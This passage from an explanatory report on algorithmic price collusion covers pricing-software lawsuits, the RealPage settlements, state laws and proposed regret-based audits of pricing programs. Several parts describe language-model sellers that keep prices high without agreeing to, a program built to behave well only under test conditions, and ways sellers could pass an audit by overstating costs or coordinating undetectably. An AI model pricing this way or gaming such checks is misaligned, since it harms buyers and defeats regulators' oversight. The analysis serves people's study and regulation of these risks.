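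No court has yet decided whether the allegation is true or the conduct unlawful. The FTC's case, filed in September 2023, also challenges Amazon's alleged penalties for sellers who charge less elsewhere. In March 2025, New Jersey and Pennsylvania permanently lost their state-law claims over the pricing project, Law360 reported. Rhodes (2026) reports in *Price Fixing* that both sides filed their final pretrial answers on 25 November 2026, with replies due on 23 December. Judge John Chun is to hear the case in Seattle without a jury from 29 March 2027, although Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether to postpone the trial.

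### Why nobody answered for the German margins

No one has been held accountable for the rise in German margins. Stations are free to set their own prices. German and EU law forbid agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, but Clark and Ershov knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any fuel brand or software firm. They add that in most countries a firm does not break competition law by independently adopting pricing software. The cartel office can order firms to repay their gains only after establishing a breach.

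The study would also be weak evidence against any particular station. Breaks in pricing behaviour can identify adopters well enough to estimate an average over many stations, but any single station may have changed its pricing for another reason. Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities take a census of pricing software at petrol stations, which would show who uses it and whether rivals share a supplier. They also describe a 2018 suggestion by Germany's Monopoly Commission, an independent advisory board, that the law might need to change if evidence of harm grew. One option was to extend liability to outside firms that supply the algorithms. Another was to make a firm that had broken competition law prove that its algorithm had not contributed.

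Since 2023, German law has also allowed the cartel office to act against a serious and lasting disruption of competition without proving that anyone broke the law. This is closer to a standard based on outcomes. The office tried to use the power on fuel wholesalers, in a case that did not concern software at the pump. SZA's *Mandanteninformation Kartellrecht* (2026) reports that a Düsseldorf court stopped that investigation.

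EU rules on AI do not fill the gap. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) use the German stations to criticise draft guidelines on reporting serious AI incidents, which are written as if a single system causes each incident. They want the guidelines to cover interactions between systems. Even then, petrol pricing would fall outside the reporting duty, because the EU's AI Act does not class it as a high-risk use.

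Since 1 April 2026, Germany has allowed each petrol station to raise its price only once a day, at noon, but to cut it at any time. It introduced the rule in response to high fuel prices during the Iran war, not to pricing software. Yet ZEW's *The 12 O’Clock Fuel Regulation* reports that retail margins on petrol rose by about 6 cents a litre after the rule took effect, more than the estimated effect of the software. One likely reason is that stations do better to start high and cut later when they cannot raise prices again until the next noon. The evidence is early, and the effect on diesel remains unclear because wholesale prices were so volatile.

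## Hotels and landlords that share pricing software: the law of agreement

In a series of American lawsuits, hotel guests and renters claim that competing hotels and landlords used one program to keep their prices high together. Nobody disputes that these competitors bought their pricing software from the same supplier, whereas the German petrol stations may or may not have done so. If the guests and renters are right, somebody intended the high prices, so they were not an emergent outcome. This difference can decide the case, because US law forbids competitors to agree on prices but allows them to arrive at the same high prices separately.

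### What US law counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890), the main US antitrust statute, forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Since every contract restrains somebody, courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, explained what a plaintiff must show.

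The law first requires an agreement. The firms need not have signed or said anything, but there must be a meeting of minds, or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". The agreement must also restrain trade unreasonably. Courts usually decide this under the "rule of reason", by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But an agreement among competitors to fix prices is illegal "per se", so the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that it did any harm. A price-fixing case therefore depends almost entirely on whether the competitors agreed.

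Plaintiffs rarely have a document or witness to prove an agreement, so courts let them argue from circumstantial evidence. They begin with parallel conduct, which means rivals doing much the same thing at much the same time. Parallel conduct alone is not enough, because rivals often behave alike without agreeing to. When the price of crude oil rises, for example, petrol stations all charge more. Plaintiffs also need "plus factors", which are facts that make an agreement more likely. The Third Circuit lists three kinds: a motive to fix prices, conduct that would be irrational for a firm in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances.

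In a market with few sellers, motive and apparently irrational conduct are weak evidence of an agreement. A seller who expects rivals to retaliate has good reason to pass up a profitable price cut even without an agreement. The Third Circuit accepts this, so cases in such markets rest mainly on signs of an actual common plan.

Competitors can conspire through a common supplier. In this hub-and-spoke conspiracy, the supplier is the hub and its dealings with each competitor are the spokes. The plaintiff must also show a rim, which is an agreement among the competitors, because without it there are only separate contracts with the same supplier.

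### What the Atlantic City guests allege

Three hotel guests sued the software company Cendyn and the companies behind several Atlantic City casino-hotels, including Caesars, Harrah's, Tropicana, Borgata and Hard Rock. A district judge dismissed the case in September 2024, before the guests could demand evidence from the companies. On appeal from such a dismissal, judges assume the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and ask only whether those claims make an agreement plausible. The Third Circuit therefore did not decide what the hotels or the software had done when it reinstated the case on 29 July 2026.

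According to the guests, Cendyn's Rainmaker software connects directly to each hotel's systems and continuously receives its current prices and occupancy, including non-public data. It processes these data along with the same kind of data from competing hotels, recommends room rates several times a day, and uploads them automatically. Both sides accept that a hotel can change the rate, but the guests say that Cendyn discouraged this. They say that only certain staff were allowed to override a recommendation, that they were supposed to do so only in times of "need and extreme circumstances", and that Cendyn scored each hotel on how often its staff overrode recommendations.

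The guests also allege that the hotels charged the recommended rate 90 per cent of the time. Guests in a separate Las Vegas lawsuit took the same figure from Cendyn's marketing, so it probably describes the company's customers in general. Even if the figure is right for Atlantic City, the hotels may have followed the recommendations so often because they trusted one another to do the same, or simply because they thought the software's advice was good.

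The guests say that all the hotels were using the software by June 2018. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8 per cent while their room revenue rose by about 22 per cent. Increases in the average daily rate ranged from $14.77 at Bally's to $60.46 at Tropicana. In 2022, the hotels rented 5 per cent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 per cent more for them.

US consumer prices rose by about 14 per cent between 2019 and 2022, which accounts for more than half of the 25 per cent. Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, shows no clear trend in its rates, and its occupancy mostly rose. The rooms it added to the city could have lowered occupancy at other hotels without any collusion, but they should also have pushed rates down, and the other hotels' rates went up.

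### Why the court found an agreement plausible

A hotel with a casino has an extra reason to fill its rooms, because guests may also gamble. According to state reports that the court cites, casinos brought in about 72 per cent of the industry's revenue in 2017 and rooms 11 per cent; in 2019 the shares were 55 and 19 per cent. Suppose a hotel rents 800 rooms at $150 a night and could rent 850 at $140. The lower rate would cut room revenue from $120,000 to $119,000. But if each of the 50 extra guests lost $100 in the casino, casino revenue would rise by $5,000 and the hotel's total revenue by $4,000, before the cost of serving those guests.

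The guests allege that the hotels kept their rates up while their rooms emptied. The court inferred collusion partly from this, writing that it could "think of no other explanation". That goes too far, because tacit collusion is another explanation. The hotel would gain few guests by offering the $140 rate if every rival would match it.

Its stronger evidence for a rim is the alleged pooling of data. Hotels normally keep their current prices and occupancy secret, because a rival that knows them can undercut them more easily. The guests allege that every hotel knew the software used all the hotels' confidential data to recommend rates, and knew that the others knew it too. They also allege that Cendyn told the hotels each could charge much more if they all adopted the software than it could on its own. A former Cendyn vice-president publicly urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". Exchanging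 information is not illegal per se, but on these facts the court found it plausible that each hotel gave up its data and followed the recommendations because it expected the others to do the same.

The district judge gave three main reasons for finding no agreement among the hotels. First, the hotels had adopted the software over 14 years, which did not look like joint action. The Third Circuit answered that the parallel conduct was the hotels' continued use of the software and the movement of their rates after 2017, not the original purchases. Second, the judge thought the guests had not explained how the software pooled data. The Third Circuit replied that the guests could hardly explain a secret program before seeing it. Third, the judge pointed out that the hotels still made the final decision on prices, but competitors who agree on a price break the law even if they sometimes charge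 a different one.

The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the hotels, asked whether petrol stations that put the same pricing formula into Excel would also be breaking the law. The court thought they would not, because each station would be using its spreadsheet separately. For software that pools confidential data, the court borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission. If "a guy named Bob" may not collect every competitor's confidential pricing information and tell them all what to charge, then an algorithm probably may not either. The test works well when competitors share an intermediary, but it doesn't help when each firm has its own program and no intermediary connects them.

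### The same software in Las Vegas

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), which concerned the same software at hotels on the Las Vegas Strip, the Ninth Circuit ruled for the hotels. The guests had first claimed that the hotels conspired through Cendyn, but they dropped that claim on appeal after the district judge dismissed it. They argued instead that the separate licences between Cendyn and each hotel, taken together, restrained trade because prices rose after the hotels signed them.

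Judge Bea, who wrote the opinion, disagreed. The licences required Cendyn to provide software and the hotels to pay for it, but a hotel did not have to follow the recommendations and could use other software. Bea compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels that their guests like to sleep late. Each hotel might then charge extra for a late check-out, but it would have the same incentive as before to compete with the others for guests.

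That comparison suits check-out times better than prices, because an adviser to several rivals can recommend to each a price that is profitable only if the others charge it too. Eschenbaum's study of Australian batteries found bids that fit this pattern. But the Las Vegas guests had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. Bea wrote that the analysis "might change" if Cendyn had shared such data. The ruling also leaves open whether a hotel restrains trade if it gives a supplier binding control over its prices.

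| | Atlantic City | Las Vegas |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Hotels agreed with each other through Cendyn | Separate licences together restrained trade |
| Pooling of confidential data | Alleged | Not alleged |
| Recommendations accepted | 90% | 90%, from Cendyn's marketing |
| Overriding a recommendation | Special permission; hotels scored on it | Special permission |
| Hotels adopted the software | 2004 to 2018 | 2004 to about 2014 |
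| Result | Case reinstated | Dismissal upheld |

The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), considers the two rulings largely compatible. It attributes the different results to differences in the claim the guests pursued, the pooling of data and the pressure to follow the software. The third explains less than the first two, because guests in both cities cited the 90 per cent figure and the need for permission to override the software. But the alleged scoring appears only in the Atlantic City case.

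The two courts therefore made different assumptions about whether the same product used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. Both assumptions can be right only if Cendyn set the product up differently in the two cities. The Atlantic City guests will now need evidence that the product did this in their city, and if they don't find any, their case will look much more like the one that failed.

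The Las Vegas guests have no appeals left. The Ninth Circuit refused in December 2025 to rehear the case before more of its judges, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al.*, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case on 20 April 2026. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* that the Supreme Court could still take up the issue through the Atlantic City case. Lower courts remain divided. Arnold & Porter lists two rent-software cases that survived motions to dismiss, against RealPage in 2023 and Yardi in 2024, and one case against the travel technology company Amadeus that a court dismissed in March 2026.

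### RealPage and the landlords

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued it in August 2024 and added several large landlords to the suit in January 2025. The department accused them of sharing confidential data and aligning their rents, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act, and accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, in violation of section 2.

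The department relied on the agreements between RealPage and each landlord, so it did not have to prove a rim, meaning an agreement among the landlords themselves. Each landlord had agreed to give RealPage confidential data, which the software used for competitors' rents. An ordinary licence, like the ones in Las Vegas, contains no such exchange. But the rule of reason normally applies to data-sharing agreements like RealPage's, so the department would have had to prove that they harmed competition.

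RealPage settled in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) gave RealPage 180 days to stop using other owners' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may still train its models on such data, but only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from current leases. Data on other owners' rents may train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving an offer. In general, the models may not detect geographic differences in other owners' data below the state level.

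Other terms limit how strongly the software can influence landlords. RealPage may not reward them for accepting a recommendation or make it harder to reject one. A landlord that lets the software accept rents automatically must set its own limits on how far they can move. Any cap on the size of a daily change must be the same for increases and decreases. RealPage also may not lead discussions among landlords about pricing strategies. A court-approved monitor checks that RealPage complies with the terms.

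These conduct rules should prevent the pooling alleged in the hotel case, but RealPage may still use public data, including competitors' advertised rents and discounts. In a July filing in the same case, the Justice Department (2026) added that data do not count as nonpublic just because a third party sells them by subscription. Landlords' programs can therefore keep reacting to one another's advertised rents, much as the German petrol stations do to posted prices.

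A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The landlord Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 homes, had made its own deal with the department and, according to Courthouse News, agreed to pay nine states $7 million. Another landlord, LivCor, settled with nine states for $7 million, and a judge approved that deal in June (MLex, 2026, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*).

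Renters brought their own case against RealPage and about 50 large landlords. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website, lists a settlement fund of $359,925,000. The fund covers people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that the court has since approved the settlements.

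Some government lawsuits continue. In September 2026, a group of states told the North Carolina court that the federal deal did not end their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the 29 March 2027 trial date in the District of Columbia's case against RealPage and several landlords. Companies have paid hundreds of millions of dollars and changed their software, but no trial has established whether they broke the law.

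### How much the software raised rents

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim collected records of which property managers had adopted pricing software and matched them with data on rents and occupancy. Managers who used the software raised rents more than others in good times and lowered them more in bad times. Better forecasting should produce this pattern without any collusion. But rents were also higher in places where managers used the software in more buildings.

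To separate the two explanations, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how readily renters move between buildings when rents change. They then calculated the rents to expect if each landlord maximised its own profit, and the rents to expect if the software's users maximised their joint profit. The joint-profit calculation fitted the data better. They put the extra cost at about $25 a month for each of 4.2 million homes, or roughly $1.26 billion a year.

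In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated a higher cost of $70 a month for each home priced with such software, or $3.8 billion in total for 2023. That works out to about 4.5 million homes, close to Calder-Wang and Kim's count, so most of the difference comes from the cost per home. The Council built on their model to calculate how far coordination would raise rents in each metropolitan area, given the share of homes priced by the software. Its estimate assumes coordination and is not separate evidence that it happened.

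Calder-Wang and Kim tested for coordination, but their test depends on the demand model. If renters are less willing to move than the model assumes, landlords acting separately would also charge more. Pricing that maximizes landlords' joint profit also doesn't prove an agreement in the legal sense, because landlords could reach it by reacting to one another. The estimates still help judge the remedy. The renters' fund covers just over seven years, but it amounts to less than a third of one year's cost to renters on Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate and less than a tenth on the White House figure.

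### New state laws

Some states have changed the law instead of waiting for the courts. The table summarises three laws from 2025.

| Law | In force from | What it forbids | Which competitor data it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 325 | 1 January 2026 | Using or supplying a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing anyone to adopt its prices | Public and nonpublic |
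| New York, rent-pricing law | 15 December 2025 | Supplying or using software that collects data from two or more landlords and recommends rents or other lease terms | Public and nonpublic |
| Connecticut, rent-pricing law | 1 January 2026 | Setting rents with software that analyses competitors' data | Nonpublic |

California's law covers every industry. It still requires an agreement, except where someone coerces another firm into adopting the algorithm's price. But a plaintiff suing under the state's antitrust act no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. The complaint has to make an agreement plausible. Guests like those in Atlantic City would have had less trouble avoiding dismissal by the first judge under that standard.

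New York's law covers only housing but goes further. A landlord that knowingly or recklessly sets rents on the advice of such software breaks the law even if it has no understanding with other landlords. In effect, the state treats use of the software as the agreement, which would otherwise be the hardest thing to prove. But the law also applies to landlords who gain nothing from coordination, such as the owner of one small building who uses the software only to avoid charging too little. RealPage sued in November 2025, arguing that the law restricts free speech because a recommended rent is a form of advice.

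Colorado's legislature also passed a ban on rent-setting software in 2025, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it, partly because he worried it would forbid harmless uses of competitors' data as well.

### Silence as consent in the EU

The EU's ban on "concerted practices" covers firms that have not made an agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. The EU's Court of Justice applied the idea to shared software in its January 2016 ruling in *Eturas*.

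Eturas ran an online booking system for Lithuanian travel agencies. In August 2009, it told them through the system's internal mail that it would limit discounts on online bookings to 3 per cent, and it changed the software to reduce larger discounts to that level automatically. Agencies could still grant larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. The Lithuanian competition authority fined Eturas and 30 agencies, although many had never replied to the message.

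The Court of Justice ruled that an agency could be presumed to have taken part if it knew of the message. The agency could rebut that presumption, for example by publicly distancing itself from the limit, reporting it to the authorities, or regularly giving larger discounts. But sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency knew of it, so the national court needed further evidence.

A firm can thus become liable by keeping quiet and continuing to use the software. The Atlantic City guests similarly need a court to infer what each hotel accepted from what it knew, but an American court would be less ready to presume participation from silence. *Eturas*, though, involved a message and a common limit. EU law also lets firms adapt intelligently to what their competitors do, as long as they act independently.

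### No hub and no shared data

A customer who sued over the language-model sellers that Fish and colleagues studied could show parallel high prices, an obvious motive and sellers that passed up profitable price cuts, but no pooled data, no messages and no common supplier of recommendations. Two sellers may use the same language model, but on the reasoning in *Gibson*, buying from the same supplier is not an agreement. California's law would not cover sellers with separate programs either, because it defines a shared algorithm as one with at least two users. New York's wording might cover a landlord's own program that collects competitors' rents, but only for housing.

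Lawyers disagreed about this gap long before pricing programs existed. In 1962, Donald Turner, a Harvard professor who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that a seller who takes account of rivals' reactions is behaving sensibly. He thought a court could hardly order the seller to ignore those reactions, and that a court that ordered lower prices instead would become a price regulator. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that tacit collusion harms buyers just as an open cartel does. In his view, a seller that raises its price hoping others will follow makes a kind of offer, which they accept by following.

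Posner later became a federal judge and applied the settled rule in a 2015 case about the price of text messages. He pointed out that if tacit collusion were illegal, an honest seller in a market with few competitors would not know what price it could safely charge. It might have to prove that its price only covered its costs.

Pricing programs weaken this objection but do not remove it. A court could order a firm to remove competitors' prices from a program or to retrain the program, whereas it cannot order a manager to forget those prices. But a program that cannot see rivals' prices also cannot respond when one of them cuts its price, and an order against retaliation could miss programs that keep prices high without retaliating.

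The Third Circuit accepts that existing antitrust law may not be fully equipped for future technology. The American Antitrust Institute asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider *Gibson* (*AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, 2025), and the Justice Department had earlier supported the guests in that case (*Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants*, 2024). But both were arguing about shared software, so even if they had won, the law would still not have covered separate programs.

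The case for extending the law is strongest if the extension is aimed at future conduct. It would be hard to justify punishing a firm, or making it pay the triple damages that US antitrust plaintiffs can demand, for a price that it neither agreed on nor foresaw. Ordering the firm to change a program, after an authority has shown that the program keeps prices high, is a much lighter burden and makes clear what the firm must do next. Proposals to test or ban particular algorithms take this approach, and they don't require proof of an agreement.

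## A proposed audit for one pricing algorithm at a time

US courts look for an agreement partly because they cannot see a manager's pricing strategy, but investigators can read or run a program. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, therefore proposed banning pricing algorithms that keep prices high by rewarding rivals for high prices and punishing them for low ones. The ban would apply whether or not anyone agreed to use the algorithms.

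### Testing a program for retaliation

Harrington's example has two firms and two prices, a low competitive one and a high one. Every program that can sustain the high price bases its price on the rival's last price, and generally charges the low price after the rival does. Banning the use of rivals' past prices would therefore be enough to stop programs from sustaining the high price in this example. Harrington does not recommend that ban for real markets, where sellers use rivals' prices for legitimate purposes such as estimating demand.

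Investigators could read a Q-learning program's pricing rule from its table. They could learn much less from a neural network's stored numbers, so they would have to feed the network invented market conditions and record its prices. To look for retaliation, they would keep costs and demand the same and change only the rivals' past prices.

Harrington suggests deciding which responses to ban by simulating many markets and looking for features that programs have when prices end up high but not when prices end up competitive. Researchers would then forbid those features and rerun the simulations to see whether prices fall. Even a good test, which flags collusive programs much more often than competitive ones, can catch many innocent firms. Suppose it flags 80 per cent of collusive programs and 5 per cent of competitive ones, and one program in 20 is collusive. Out of every thousand programs,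 it would flag 40 collusive ones and about 48 competitive ones.

Harrington expects the features that make pricing programs useful to differ from those that support collusion, but this is doubtful for price matching, which can do both. A test for retaliation would also miss sellers that keep prices high while barely reacting to each other, as the language models did.

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose auditing what a pricing program did in the market instead of testing it. They argue that a test can cover only a small part of the conditions the program will meet in use, and that a firm could build a program that behaves well only under test conditions, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions.

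### Missed profit as evidence

When every seller charges a high price, each passes up the extra profit it could earn that round by undercutting the others. The audit measures this missed profit, which computer scientists call regret. The auditor does not need to know why the seller passed it up or see the rivals' programs.

Let p_t be the seller's price in round t, c its unit cost, and x_t(p) the number of units it would have sold at price p, given what its rivals charged in that round. Its profit at price p is u_t(p) = (p − c) × x_t(p). Ordinary regret compares the seller's actual profit over T rounds with what the best single price would have earned:

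ordinary regret = max over q of (1/T) × Σ [u_t(q) − u_t(p_t)]

Calibrated regret, also called swap regret, allows a different replacement for each price the seller used:

calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)]

Here σ is a replacement rule, such as "charge 6 whenever you charged 10, and leave your other prices alone".

Both formulas hold rivals' prices fixed, so a seller cannot defend a high price by saying that rivals would have retaliated against a cut. This partly answers Turner's objection, because an auditor can check whether a program priced as if its rivals would not react.

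Suppose 100 buyers arrive each round, a unit costs 2, and two sellers can each charge 6 or 10.

| Seller's price | Rival's price | Units sold | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 40 | 320 |
| 6 | 10 | 90 | 360 |
| 6 | 6 | 50 | 200 |
| 10 | 6 | 10 | 80 |

The competitive price is 6, because charging 6 earns the seller more than charging 10 whatever the rival does. Over ten rounds, the rival always charges 10, while the seller charges 10 eight times and 6 twice. The seller earns 8 × 320 + 2 × 360 = 3,280. It would have earned 3,600 by charging 6 every round, so its calibrated regret is 320/10, or 32 a round. Suppose the regulator sets a target of 10 a round. A seller fails the audit if its estimated regret, plus a margin for error, is more than twice the target, here 20, so this one fails.

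Ordinary regret is also 32 here. The two measures can differ when the seller has more prices to choose from. Hartline and colleagues show this with a seller whose unit cost is 0.10 and whose rival always charges 0.66. Buyers value each product at anything from 0 to 1, and the seller privately knows when a buyer values both products at 0.50 or less. It charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66.

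Under the paper's demand model, this earns the seller 0.178 per buyer. The best single price, about 0.52, would earn 0.177, so the seller has no ordinary regret. But it would earn 0.191 if it kept the 0.30 price and replaced 0.66 with 0.60. Ordinary regret doesn't show this loss because the profit from sorting buyers offsets what the seller loses by failing to compete for the better-paying ones.

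Ordinary regret can also mislead an audit when neither seller has private information about buyers. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proves that a rival can still steer many common learning programs towards high prices. Both sellers earn more than they would under competition, but the ordinary regret of both shrinks towards zero, so an audit of ordinary regret would pass them both.

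### Estimating sales at prices the seller did not charge

An auditor can see how many units the seller sold at a price of 10, but not how many it would have sold at 6 in the same round. Hartline and colleagues solve this by having the seller choose its prices partly at random. For each round, the seller records the probability it gave to each price, the price it drew and the number of units it sold. The researchers suggest using cryptography to prove that the draws were genuine.

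Suppose the seller in the ten-round example charged 10 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.2. For each round, the auditor divides sales by the probability of the price charged and enters zero for the other price. For a price of 6, the entries are 90/0.2 = 450 in two rounds and zero in eight, an average of 90. For a price of 10, they are 40/0.8 = 50 in eight rounds and zero in two, an average of 40. The estimated regret is 0.8 × (4 × 90 − 8 × 40), or 32 again. The estimates are exact here because the draws split eight to two. In general they are right only on average, so the auditor adds a margin for error, which is larger when the seller rarely tries some prices.

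This version works only if the seller gives every price some chance in every round. The 2025 refinement drops that condition, and the auditor assumes that any price the seller left out would have sold as much as it possibly could. Since sales don't rise when the price rises, a price of $3.00 cannot sell more than $2.99 would have. A shop that skips $3.00 but charges $2.99 therefore loses at most a cent per sale in the calculation. If the seller never charged less than the price it left out, the auditor assumes that every buyer would have bought at that price. In the example, the auditor would treat a seller that always charged 10 as if it could have sold 100 units at 6, which gives a regret of 80. Hartline and colleagues think it is the seller's job to supply evidence that it competes.

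If every seller's calibrated regret shrinks to zero, their prices settle into a pattern called a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller can gain by replacing one of its prices with another, even after accounting for what its own price reveals about its rivals' prices. In the example above, the only such pattern has both sellers charging 6. So this rule, which applies to each seller separately, would prevent high prices in markets like this one if every seller met it.

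The auditor also would not need to know whether Q-learning programs with high prices, like those in the experiments, were punishing price cuts or had merely learned badly, because they would fail the audit either way. If two programs settle at 1.78 in the original market, each could earn about 0.031 more a round by charging 1.62 while the other stayed at 1.78. The auditor also would not have to decide whether the leader or the follower was to blame in Lee's market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers. At their average prices, Lee's demand formula gives a regret of about 0.08 a round for each Gemini seller and 0.06 for each DeepSeek seller, which is large compared with the competitive profit of 0.0815.

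The audit's verdict applies to the recorded market data rather than to the seller's program. Hartline and colleagues imagine a seller that flips a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one. If the coin picks the competitive program, the seller passes. They argue that no auditor could do better with only the market data.

### High prices without a threat

The guarantee requires every seller to pass the audit. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen when only one of two sellers would pass. In the paper's simplest market, the goods are identical and cost nothing to make, one buyer arrives each round, and the cheaper seller makes the sale. Each buyer will pay up to 1, but competition pushes the price almost to zero.

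One seller, the learner, uses an algorithm whose regret shrinks to zero whatever its rival does. The other draws its price at random from the same distribution every round, say uniformly between 0 and 1, whatever the learner does. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p × (1 − p) on average. The best price is 0.50, which earns 0.25, and the learner eventually finds it. The random seller then makes the sale only when it draws a price below 0.50. This happens half the time, at an average price of 0.25, so it earns 0.125 on average. Buyers therefore pay 0.375 on average, although the competitive price is close to zero.

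The random seller can do better by choosing a different distribution. Suppose it charges more than p with probability c/p, for any p from c up to 1. The learner then earns p × c/p = c at every price in that range. A tiny adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. At that price, the learner makes the sale only when the random seller draws exactly 1, which happens with probability c. The random seller makes the sale in the other rounds, earning c × ln(1/c) on average. That average is largest when c is 1/e, or about 0.37. Each seller then earns about 0.37, and buyers pay about 0.74, which matches what Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found numerically.

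The random seller keeps prices high by often charging so much that the learner has no reason to go low. This isn't a threat, because the random seller never responds to the learner's prices. If the learner has no calibrated regret, neither seller can gain more than a vanishing amount by switching to any other algorithm, so neither is making a mistake in its choice. Many economists had thought that high prices needed either a threat or a failure to maximise profit.

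The learner would pass the audit, and the random seller would fail badly. The learner priced just below 1, so the random seller could have undercut it every round and earned almost 1 instead of 0.37, which makes its regret about 0.63. In practice, the learner would have responded by lowering its own price, but regret holds the rival's prices fixed, so this response doesn't reduce the random seller's regret.

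Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to change. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that collusion requires at least two complicit parties and that the learner is only competing. Hartline also thinks regulators may struggle to tell a seller that manipulates the market from one that prices naively, and concludes that regulators must regulate both.

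Hartline's distinction works well for assigning blame. The learner did everything the audit could require, and only the random seller chose a strategy that depends on influencing its rival. But the learner earned just as much from the high prices, so buyers would recover only half of the overcharge if it were allowed to keep its profit.

### When only some sellers comply

Partial compliance can still bring prices down when there are more sellers. Collina and colleagues study the same kind of market with N sellers, some of whom set prices by hand. They assume these sellers behave like no-regret learners, so the results also apply to sellers that comply with a regret rule.

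Their limit on prices after one seller switches follows from the definition of regret. If the seller earns only c a round after switching, its rivals' lowest price can be above p in at most a fraction c/p of rounds, because otherwise the seller could have earned more than c a round by always charging p. The average market price can therefore be at most c × (1 + ln(1/c)). When c is 1/N, this is the limit of (ln N + 1)/N given earlier.

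The effect on price depends heavily on which seller switches to the rule. Collina and colleagues construct a market in which the most profitable seller slightly undercuts the others, who don't cut their own prices because they fear one another's retaliation. If that seller starts following the rule, its behavior barely changes and the price stays near 1. They conclude that a regulator may gain more by auditing the less profitable sellers.

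When several sellers comply, the guarantee is stronger. With M compliant sellers, the market price can be at most about M/e^(M−1):

| Compliant sellers | Highest possible average price |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.09 |

These limits hold whatever the other sellers do. A single compliant seller offers no such protection if its rivals adapt to it. A regulator could therefore tolerate some non-compliance in a market with many sellers, but in a market with two sellers it would need both to comply. The figures would not apply directly to markets where buyers choose a seller for reasons other than price.

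### Passing the audit at high prices

A seller with a high price can pass the audit if the auditor overestimates its costs. The auditor usually knows only a range of possible costs and uses the one most favorable to the seller. In the ten-round example, the regret at an assumed cost of c is 0.8 × (140 − 50c). It is 32 at the true cost of 2, falls to the limit of 20 at 2.30, and reaches zero at 2.80. Ignoring the margin for error, the seller would pass if the regulator considered a cost of 2.30 plausible.

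Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with two Q-learning sellers. The sellers settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. The researchers recommend investigating costs separately in each market, and suggest that companies selling pricing software could be required to log the costs their customers enter. Those logs would help catch a program that overprices by itself, but not a seller that deliberately enters a false cost.

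Fast rivals create another problem because the audit treats all sellers as setting their prices at the same moment and keeping them for the whole round. If a petrol station's rival matches every cut within five minutes and the audit uses hourly rounds, the station's records will show that price cuts lose money, so it can keep its price high and pass. The same is true of a slow online seller whose rival responds at once with its most profitable price. Each seller is doing the best it can according to its records, yet both charge more than the competitive price. The auditor could use rounds shorter than the rivals' reaction time, but then each round would contain fewer sales.

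Sellers might also coordinate without showing unusual regret. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes profitable collusion in which each seller's prices have the same distribution as in a competitive market. The coordination is in how the sellers' prices move together. Regret-based audits could not distinguish this from an honest market, and the researchers reproduced the effect with language models. They recommend that regulators ask how many independent decision-makers a market has, which public data can show. A rule for each seller alone would not be enough for this kind of conduct.

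### The burden on honest sellers

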